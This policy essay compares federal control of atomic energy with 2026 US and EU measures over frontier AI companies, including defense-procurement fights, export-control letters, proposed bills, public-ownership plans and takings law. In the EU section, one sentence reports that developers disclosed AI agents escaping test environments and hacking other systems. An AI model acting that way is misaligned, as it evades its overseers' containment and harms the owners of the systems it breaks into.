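The government kept enrichment, the most dangerous step in making the fuel, for more than 40 years after it let private companies own reactors. From 1969 utilities could bring their own uranium to federal plants and pay to have it enriched, but the United States had no private enrichment company until 1998, when the government sold its enrichment business to investors for about $1.9 billion. The new company, USEC, filed for bankruptcy in 2014.

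### An agency that promoted what it regulated

The 1954 Act required the Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to keep it safe. According to the NRC's *History*, the Commission tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would stop the industry from growing. This was hard because every safety rule could make an unproven technology more expensive.

This arrangement faced an early test in 1956, when a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor near Detroit using an experimental design. The Commission's safety advisers reported that there was not enough information to be sure it could operate there safely. The Commission withheld their report and approved construction, reasoning that the group could resolve the doubts before it got an operating license.

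Labor unions sued, and an appeals court ruled for them. In 1961 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Commission could leave its final safety decision until the plant was complete. Two justices objected that it would be much harder to refuse a license after a company had spent its money. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and part of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The company permanently closed the plant in 1972.

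Public hearings did little to correct the problem. Fenton notes that people who challenged a plant's safety could not see files in which the Commission's staff had raised the same concerns. In 1971 a federal appeals court criticized the Commission for avoiding its duties under a new environmental law.

President Gerald Ford signed a law dividing the Atomic Energy Commission on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another agency took over research, promotion and weapons. Both opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

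Separating regulation from promotion removed the formal conflict of interest but did not by itself make the regulator strict. After part of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, a presidential commission found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of the NRC's staff and habits had come from the old Atomic Energy Commission.

### Whether the monopoly delayed civilian power

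TIME wrote that the 1946 Act "blocks the gateway" to commercial atomic power. Turchetti quotes a similar complaint from 1948 by the scientist Karl Cohen, who argued that the law shut out private initiative because companies could work only on pieces of the Commission's master plan. The law did bar American companies from building their own power reactors before 1954, but this delayed civilian power only if someone would otherwise have built one.

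The best evidence comes from four teams of utilities and manufacturers that the Commission allowed to study its secret reactor data in 1951, at their own expense. They concluded that reactors could generate electricity but could not yet compete with coal on electricity alone. Most thought a plant might be profitable if the government also bought its plutonium for weapons. Their doubts are more convincing because the companies wanted Congress to open the industry and so had a reason to be optimistic.

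Experience after 1954 supports them. The first large American nuclear plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. The government owned the reactor and paid most of its cost, while Duquesne Light supplied the site and the generating equipment. The plant's electricity cost roughly ten times as much as power from coal. Commonwealth Edison, the successor to Samuel Insull's company in Chicago, opened a reactor in 1960 without a direct federal subsidy, but other companies contributed a third of the agreed price to gain experience.

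Foreign programs also suggest that state ownership was not the main obstacle. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger plant in 1956. Both were government projects, and the British reactors also made plutonium for weapons. The American government had generated a little electricity from a reactor in Idaho in 1951, but it gave priority to bombs and submarines. If the monopoly slowed civilian power, these priorities probably mattered more than the ban on private owners.

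Companies might have reduced costs sooner if they had started in 1946, but they would have needed enriched uranium from government plants and knowledge from government laboratories. The leading American design, the pressurized-water reactor, came out of the Navy's submarine program. Opening the field earlier might have brought forward some private research by a few years, but it probably would not have produced cheap electricity in the early 1950s.

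Utilities did not order reactors in large numbers until the mid-1960s, about a decade after Congress allowed it. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price that looked competitive with coal. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants this way and lost large sums on them. Utilities took the low prices as a sign that the technology was ready and ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967 alone.

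The optimism was premature. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that the 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Fenton blames much of the later slowdown on environmental requirements and the delays they caused. Stricter rules did raise costs, but so did high interest rates, inexperienced builders and designs that changed during construction. Utilities also needed fewer plants once growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973, and they eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

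## Frontier AI: government control without ownership

In 2026 the US government repeatedly limited what AI companies could do with their own models, without buying or taking over any of the companies. It relied mostly on procurement rules, export controls and requests. Private investors had paid for most of frontier AI, so the companies' owners could argue that they had taken the financial risk. Atomic contractors could not make that argument, because taxpayers had paid for atomic energy.

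| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Legal basis | Right at stake | Payment to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Threatened to make Anthropic supply its model on the Pentagon's terms | Defense Production Act | Setting terms of use | None, though an actual order would have paid for the service |
| February–March | Declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Two procurement laws | Choosing customers | None |
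| June 2 | Invited companies to give officials early access to new models | Presidential order | Excluding outsiders from unreleased models | None offered |
| June 12–30 | Required a license for foreigners to use two Anthropic models | Export-control law | Choosing customers | None |
| December | Reportedly asked two companies to pause cryptography research | A request, not an order | Deciding what to develop | None reported |

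### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Anthropic had sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that barred their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not agree by that Friday, as law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

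The act dates from the Korean War. Its first title gives the president three powers over private companies:

- **Priority:** a company must fill a defense order before its other orders.
- **Compelled acceptance:** a company must take on a contract that it would rather refuse.
- **Allocation:** the president can decide how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions.

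The Pentagon routinely uses the first power, including for software. The government has used the other two less often. Officials rationed aluminum and copper during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have seldom ruled on how far these powers go. President Biden had already applied the act to AI in 2023, using a separate part that only lets the government collect information.

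Suppose the Army orders 100 million hours of Larkfield's existing model. Larkfield might have to make other customers wait, but it would collect its usual $7 an hour, or $700 million. It would lose only its choice of whom to serve first. Now suppose Larkfield has trained the model not to select human targets, and the Army orders a version that will. Larkfield would have to retrain the model and, even if paid for the work, would lose its choice not to build such a version.

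The law clearly covers the first order but may not cover the second. Under a federal regulation, a company can normally reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies have read the law more broadly. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have needed to grant such a power explicitly.

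The Pentagon's likely demand fell between these two cases. The Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, and Anthropic could supply that without changing the model's weights. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of its service and that nobody could buy Claude without them. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the broad language on allocation arguably favors the government.

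He thinks an order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York rejected that attempt in one case. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion. Anthropic could also have argued that choosing how to train a model is speech. No court had to decide, because the government turned to a different law.

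### The supply-chain designation

Between February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. They told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Rozenshtein had already noted that it was hard to call a company a security risk while claiming the country's defense depended on its product.

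Anthropic could still use, change and sell Claude, but it had fewer potential buyers. Any customer may stop buying from a supplier it dislikes. The ban on contractors went much further, because it restricted whom other private companies could deal with.

The Pentagon had used two separate procurement laws (Anthropic's appeal brief, 2026). Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and the results conflicted.

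| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | March 26: suspended the designation | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August: for Anthropic | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |

In March the California judge wrote that the government's measures appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation", according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The judge found that the measures went far beyond the Pentagon's stated concern about controlling its own use of AI. In August the court called the record behind the designation "slim" and ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

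The appeals court was less sympathetic. In April it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but declined to pause the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

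The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any frontier developer, because a company that runs and updates its own model always has some influence over it. The ordinary control that comes with owning a product could become grounds for excluding a company from government work. The California ruling protects Anthropic from punishment for its views, but the Pentagon can still refuse to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms and choose a competitor.

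### Early access and export controls

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

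Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order stated that this part did not authorize a mandatory license. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the framework would have gaps if major developers declined to join. An article in Just Security argued that the president could not have made the framework compulsory without a statute, and the order relied on none.

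Ten days later the Commerce Department did impose a license requirement on one company, Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company on June 12 that no foreign national anywhere could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without the department's permission. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

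The government was worried about a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic nonetheless said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and it did not claim that ownership entitled it to release whatever it liked.

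Lutnick's main authority was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several problems with applying these rules to Anthropic:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
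- Its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.
- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. Commerce often sends private letters requiring export licenses, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually concern sales to specific customers, such as Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the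 decision and did not have to.

On June 26 Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on July 1. In return the company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, according to DW. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. The restriction lasted less than three weeks but gave the government continuing influence over models Anthropic had not yet built.

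Neither Anthropic nor its customers received compensation. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority.

### Licensing in practice

Other companies noticed what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it released the model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

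Adam Conner, a policy researcher at the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events created a licensing system in all but name. He concedes that no single step did so, but says the government was deciding what standards a model must meet, who could use it first and when the public could have it. He also sees the export controls as an implicit threat to any company that refused to cooperate.

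The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

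Calling this licensing is problematic for two reasons. No statute required OpenAI to wait for approval. The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It therefore does little about advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

Conner is still largely right about American companies that keep their weights private. Anthropic lost its two best models within hours of receiving a letter, so a competitor had good reason to treat a request as an order. The arrangement also lacked protections that licensed companies usually have. Even the Federal Radio Commission, with its vague standard of "public interest", worked under a published law and had to defend its decisions in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst kind of licensing, because it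 came after release and followed no agreed test.

Conner's main concern is favoritism. He suggests that under secret rules, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and deny the Democrats early access to the same model. He presents this as a hypothetical and concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

### Voluntary commitments and the cryptography request

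In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House statement promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as continued self-regulation. On December 3 the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines for four of the statement's goals, though the accord remained nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that company board reviews and standards for controlling models are due in January.

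OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret, and had told the government about this work. That same week, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause the research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The NSA also urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

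The request had a similar aim to the atomic secrecy rules of 1946, but violating those rules could lead to prison, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully decline. They might still have been reluctant to do so, given the events of June. The NSA had a strong case for caution, since publishing a practical attack could expose systems before anyone had time to repair them.

### Three bills in Congress

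By December 4, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills that would give federal control of frontier AI a statutory basis, but none had become law. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Don Beyer and two colleagues |
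| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Approval before every release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet federal standards |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Not the main mechanism | Yes |
| Distinctive power | Blocking a dangerous model | Licensing releases | Limiting how fast capabilities grow |

According to Hashim and colleagues, MONITOR would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. An earlier version, which the Foundation for American Innovation praised, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

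The SAFE AI Act would intrude furthest on an owner's right to decide what to build. Government evaluators would test a model before its developer could use it even internally, for example to design the next model. A rule about public release would not cover that use. Regulators could also require the developer to keep people in charge of the research and limit how quickly its models improved.

SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. Owners would bear more of the financial risk while losing some control, whereas Congress shielded nuclear companies from much of their liability in 1957. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months, a long time at the current pace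 of AI development.

### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale in Europe. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August. For Larkfield, which has $7 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $210 million.

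Companies do not need the Commission's approval before each release, so the European system is less restrictive at that stage than MONITOR would be. Its advantage over the American arrangement of 2026 is that companies can read the rules and challenge the Commission's decisions in court. The Commission can fine a company and limit its access to European customers, but it does not acquire the company's shares, weights or profits.

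The first major test of the AI Act may come soon. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the law is much stronger on selling models than on developing them. SAFE's rules on internal use would fill that gap in the United States.

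### The "soft nationalization" forecast

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted "soft nationalization", in which the US government would gradually gain control of frontier AI without owning the companies. They argued that the government would intervene because advanced AI would matter greatly to military power and American companies led the field. They expected officials to add controls as their concerns grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

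Cheng and Katzke thought a complete takeover was unlikely because several of the companies were worth more than $1 trillion, their AI laboratories were closely tied to their other businesses, and American politicians generally favored private competition. The government could get most of what it wanted by limiting customers, restricting releases, inspecting models or controlling research.

The government used or sought versions of all four in 2026. The forecast is more impressive because the Trump administration had first promised to leave AI companies alone. But it is hard to disprove, since "soft nationalization" covers nearly everything between ordinary regulation and a takeover.

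Some details fit Cheng and Katzke's predictions less well. They expected officials to choose controls that suited a security problem, but a federal court found that one of the government's main actions was retaliation against a critic. Control did not grow steadily either, since Commerce withdrew its license requirement after 18 days. They also thought the government would avoid slowing American research unless it had an agreement that included China. The reported cryptography request and the SAFE AI draft both cast doubt on that assumption, though they are only a request and a proposal.

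It is unclear whether the practical obstacles to a takeover would stop the government in an emergency. In 1917 it took control of the railroads first and settled the payments afterwards. If a government believed an AI system threatened the country, the size of the company that owned it might be a much smaller obstacle than Cheng and Katzke supposed. Nothing in 2026 tested this, because the government could get most of what it asked for by sending a letter.

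## Frontier AI: proposals for public ownership

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic kept two models off the market for almost three weeks, but it gave the public no share of the company's profits and no vote on what the company built next. Several proposals would provide one or both by making the state an owner. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half the stock of every large AI company. The Trump administration has discussed much smaller stakes, and a few writers want the government to take over whole companies.

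### Half of the stock

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that this includes data centers, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics, and models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Each company would hand over 50% of its equity as a one-time tax. A company that refused would still owe the stock, plus a $1 million penalty. Smaller companies would owe the tax when they passed the threshold, according to Avi-Yonah.

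Google and similar companies would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. The AI company could not share officers or directors with the rest of the business, and neither could own stock in the other. Google's advertising profits could therefore no longer pay for its AI research.

A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half the votes, the commission could defeat any proposal that needed a majority of shareholders, but it would need at least one other shareholder to pass its own. Shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model, so seats on the board would matter more. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also asked for equal representation on the board.

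Munis (2026) reports in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. It was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Democrats won both houses in November (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026), but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

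### Where $1,000 a year comes from

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000. With a population of about 340 million, the sum works:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 each

But half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion only if the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. The Washington Examiner article put half the equity of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. The Deep Dive (2026) reported valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI, so half their combined equity would be worth about $0.9 trillion.

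| Companies counted | Value of the public's half | 5% payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Top seven, by the Washington Examiner's count | $2.5 trillion | $125 billion | $370 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic only | $0.9 trillion | $45 billion | $130 |

The estimates probably differ mainly in which companies they include. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has been worth about $5 trillion alone, so the Examiner's seven almost certainly exclude it. Including Nvidia would add $2.5 trillion to the fund and about $370 to each person's payment. The AI divisions of Google and Microsoft are even harder to count because they have no share price of their own.

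Even a $7 trillion fund might not be able to pay $350 billion a year. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Large American companies typically pay a little over 1% of their market value in dividends. At 1.2%, the fund would receive $84 billion, or about $250 per person.

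OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable in June, a problem Sanders acknowledged. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Alaska's oil fund, one of the models for Sanders's proposal, also makes about 5% of its average value available each year, but it owns a broad mix of investments and can sell them.

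Sanders replied that Americans could not lose money on the shares: "We're not buying it. We're getting it." That is true of the Treasury, but many Americans already own shares in these companies through pension funds and retirement accounts, and those holdings would lose about half their value.

The estimate also assumes that the transfer would not lower share prices. Investors would pay less for a company if a public commission could block its most profitable product. If prices fell by 30%, the fund would start at $4.9 trillion and the payment would be about $720, even if the companies could afford the dividends.

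### Smaller stakes by agreement

Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public" through federal stakes in AI companies. Sam Altman had been promoting the idea to the administration for a year, and people were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the stock into Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The talks were at an early stage and the administration had decided nothing.

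On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same. Reuters could not verify the report (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026), and it was unclear whether OpenAI's competitors would agree. At OpenAI's March valuation, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $125 to each American if the government sold it all.

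OpenAI had reasons to make such an offer, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and the administration had just asked it to delay GPT-5.6. A company that depends on the government's goodwill cannot easily refuse it a stake, and the Cato Institute doubts how voluntary such deals can be.

The administration had already become a shareholder in more than two dozen companies in other industries, according to Wilkins and Tucker. In May it announced $2 billion in stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, about half of it in IBM. The government put money into those deals, whereas OpenAI reportedly offered to give its stock away. That would leave OpenAI's existing investors with all the financial risk and slightly less of the reward.

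### Taking over whole companies

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors abandoned them. They argue this could happen because new models lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source competitors give similar models away. Schneier and Sanders would then make the two companies into federal agencies, part national laboratory and part public utility. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

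This plan fits the argument from risk better than Sen. Sanders's does. The investors would have taken a risk and lost, so they would have no profits for the public to take. But the plan's condition has not been met. Although Anthropic made a loss, its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. The pay rule could also defeat the plan's purpose, because much of what the public would acquire is the skill of people who could leave. The government used contractors to run its atomic plants partly because it could not easily hire people with the skills it needed.

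Charles Jennings, who once worked at an AI lab affiliated with Caltech, called for federal ownership in a 2023 Politico essay, which Portside reprinted as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. He wanted to nationalize "key parts of AI" under a Humane AI Commission loosely modeled on the Atomic Energy Commission, according to *What AI nationalization could really look like*. After Anthropic announced Mythos in 2026, he called for government testing and approval of models, which is closer to licensing than to ownership. An AI commission would face a large expense that the atomic one did not, because it would have to acquire its laboratories from private investors. In 1946 the government already owned the atomic plants, the bombs and nearly all the material.

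*How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in the journalist Spencer Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, calls for outright expropriation. Ackerman starts from the contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in July 2025. He asks what should follow if an industry crucial to national security is also a bubble about to burst. Confiscating the companies without payment would conflict directly with the Fifth Amendment. The plans by Ackerman, by Jennings, and by Schneier and Nathan Sanders are published arguments rather than bills.

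### A tax or a taking

Sen. Sanders's plan depends on whether a court would accept that handing over stock is a tax. Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy that calling it a tax makes no difference. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept cable equipment on her roof. He reasons that if occupying a few feet of roof is a taking, requiring a company to hand over half its stock must be one too.

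Shares don't physically occupy a building the way cable equipment does, so *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case about raisins, is a closer comparison. To keep prices up, a federal program made raisin growers give the government part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though growers could receive some of the money if the government later sold the raisins.

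Sanders's best answer is a 1929 Supreme Court case about oyster shells. The Court upheld a Maryland law that required oyster packers to give the state 10% of their empty shells, or the equivalent in money, to get a license. It found little difference between a tax in cash and a tax in shells. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* relies on this case to argue that if Congress could charge a company $5 billion in cash, it could accept $5 billion in stock instead. The article adds that the tax would fall on shareholders, who can afford it, and would compensate the public for work that AI companies used without consent.

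However, the Court said in the raisin case that the oyster case was different because wild oysters belonged to Maryland until someone lawfully caught them, so the state could attach conditions to their use. Sanders makes a similar claim about AI when he calls human knowledge a public resource. But no law makes that knowledge federal property, and much of the material that companies used for training belongs to particular authors. Somin thinks those authors should sue, since giving stock to the government would not repay them. Some have, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

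The stock's voting rights are a further difficulty. Taking a tenth of the shells gave Maryland no say in how a packer ran its business, whereas Sanders wants the stock partly to control the companies. Congress could avoid this problem with a cash tax on AI companies' profits, which would give the public money but no power over what the companies build. A tax on owning property has its own constitutional problem, because Congress must divide "direct" taxes among the states by population unless they are taxes on income. Sanders's defenders would have to argue that his is a tax on doing business in AI rather than on owning property.

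Somin has the stronger case under current law. If he is right, a court might let the government keep the stock but make it pay the full value, which Sanders estimates at $7 trillion.

### The president's power to seize

The steel case of 1952 concerned who in the government can order a seizure. During the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike over pay. On April 8 President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. A 1947 labor law allowed Truman to seek a court order delaying the strike, but he chose not to.

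The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. When Congress wrote the 1947 law, it considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Truman returned the mills, and the strike began.

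Justice William Douglas wrote that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because the government must pay for what it seizes and only Congress can provide the money. Congress had authorized and funded the seizure of the railroads in the First World War, when it guaranteed their owners a standard return. Douglas's argument also matters for any purchase of an AI company.

*Youngstown* would be a serious obstacle for a president who tried to take over an AI laboratory by executive order, but it would not stop Sanders's plan, because his tax would be an act of Congress. The Defense Production Act once allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A negotiated stake avoids the problem if the company freely agrees. Somin believes that deals obtained through regulatory pressure are also open to legal challenge, though less clearly unconstitutional than Sanders's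 tax.

### Trade secrets as property

A government that wanted AI to be public might try to publish a company's model weights without buying the company. AI developers rely heavily on secrecy to protect what they own. According to Musser, weights probably cannot be copyrighted because a mathematical process produces them, and most improvements in training are too general or too scattered to patent. Trade secret law does protect them, but only until they become public.

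In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be private property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given federal regulators secret data about its pesticides, and the regulators wanted to use it to approve competitors' products. The Court held that this would be a taking for data Monsanto had submitted while the law promised secrecy. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted in other periods, because it had no promise to rely on.

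If the government destroys all of a property's economic value, it must normally pay the owner. If some value remains, courts weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and how closely the government's action resembled a seizure. Deciding which property to measure is the hard part.

If Congress made Larkfield publish its weights and the company's value fell from $30 billion to $12 billion, the secret would be worth nothing, but the company would keep 40% of its value. Two federal appeals judges disagreed on a similar question when tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law requiring them to disclose ingredients. Both found the law unconstitutional, but one thought disclosure destroyed the secret completely, while the other preferred to weigh the three factors.

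xAI's lawsuit against California tests a much milder rule. On March 4, 2026 a federal court refused to suspend AB 2013, because xAI had not shown that a general description of its training data would reveal any trade secret. The company had appealed by June. The ruling therefore says little about a law that required more detail, let alone one that required a company to publish its weights.

Musser suggests that legislators not promise secrecy when companies submit information, and that they set up arbitration to value any secrets disclosed. Courts have also excused the government from paying compensation in some emergencies. But a law that destroyed most of a frontier company's value would invite a claim nearly as large as the company's price.

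### What a purchase would cost

At the valuations The Deep Dive reported, buying both Anthropic and OpenAI would cost about $1.8 trillion, roughly as much as the federal deficit in 2025. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5%, it would pay about $82 billion a year in interest. A 5% stake in each would cost about $91 billion. These figures are rough because the reported prices date from the spring and buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the market price.

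Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Reported valuations of private companies are weak evidence of that price. They are usually calculated by taking the price per share from a sale of a small number of new shares, often with special protections for the buyer, and multiplying it by the total number of shares in the company. Even a reliable share price reflects guesses about profits many years away.

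Larkfield earns $3 billion a year. If investors require a 10% return, a steady or growing profit is worth:

value = next year's profit ÷ (10% − yearly growth)

| What happens to Larkfield's profit | Value of the company |
|---|---|
| Competitors eliminate it after three years | $7.5 billion |
| It stays at $3 billion | $30 billion |
| It grows 5% a year | $60 billion |
| It grows 8% a year | $150 billion |

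Experts for the government would argue for the first row and cite Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who think frontier models are becoming interchangeable. Experts for the shareholders would argue for the last row. A judge could instead look at the $10 billion that investors put in, but this would deny them any reward for their success.

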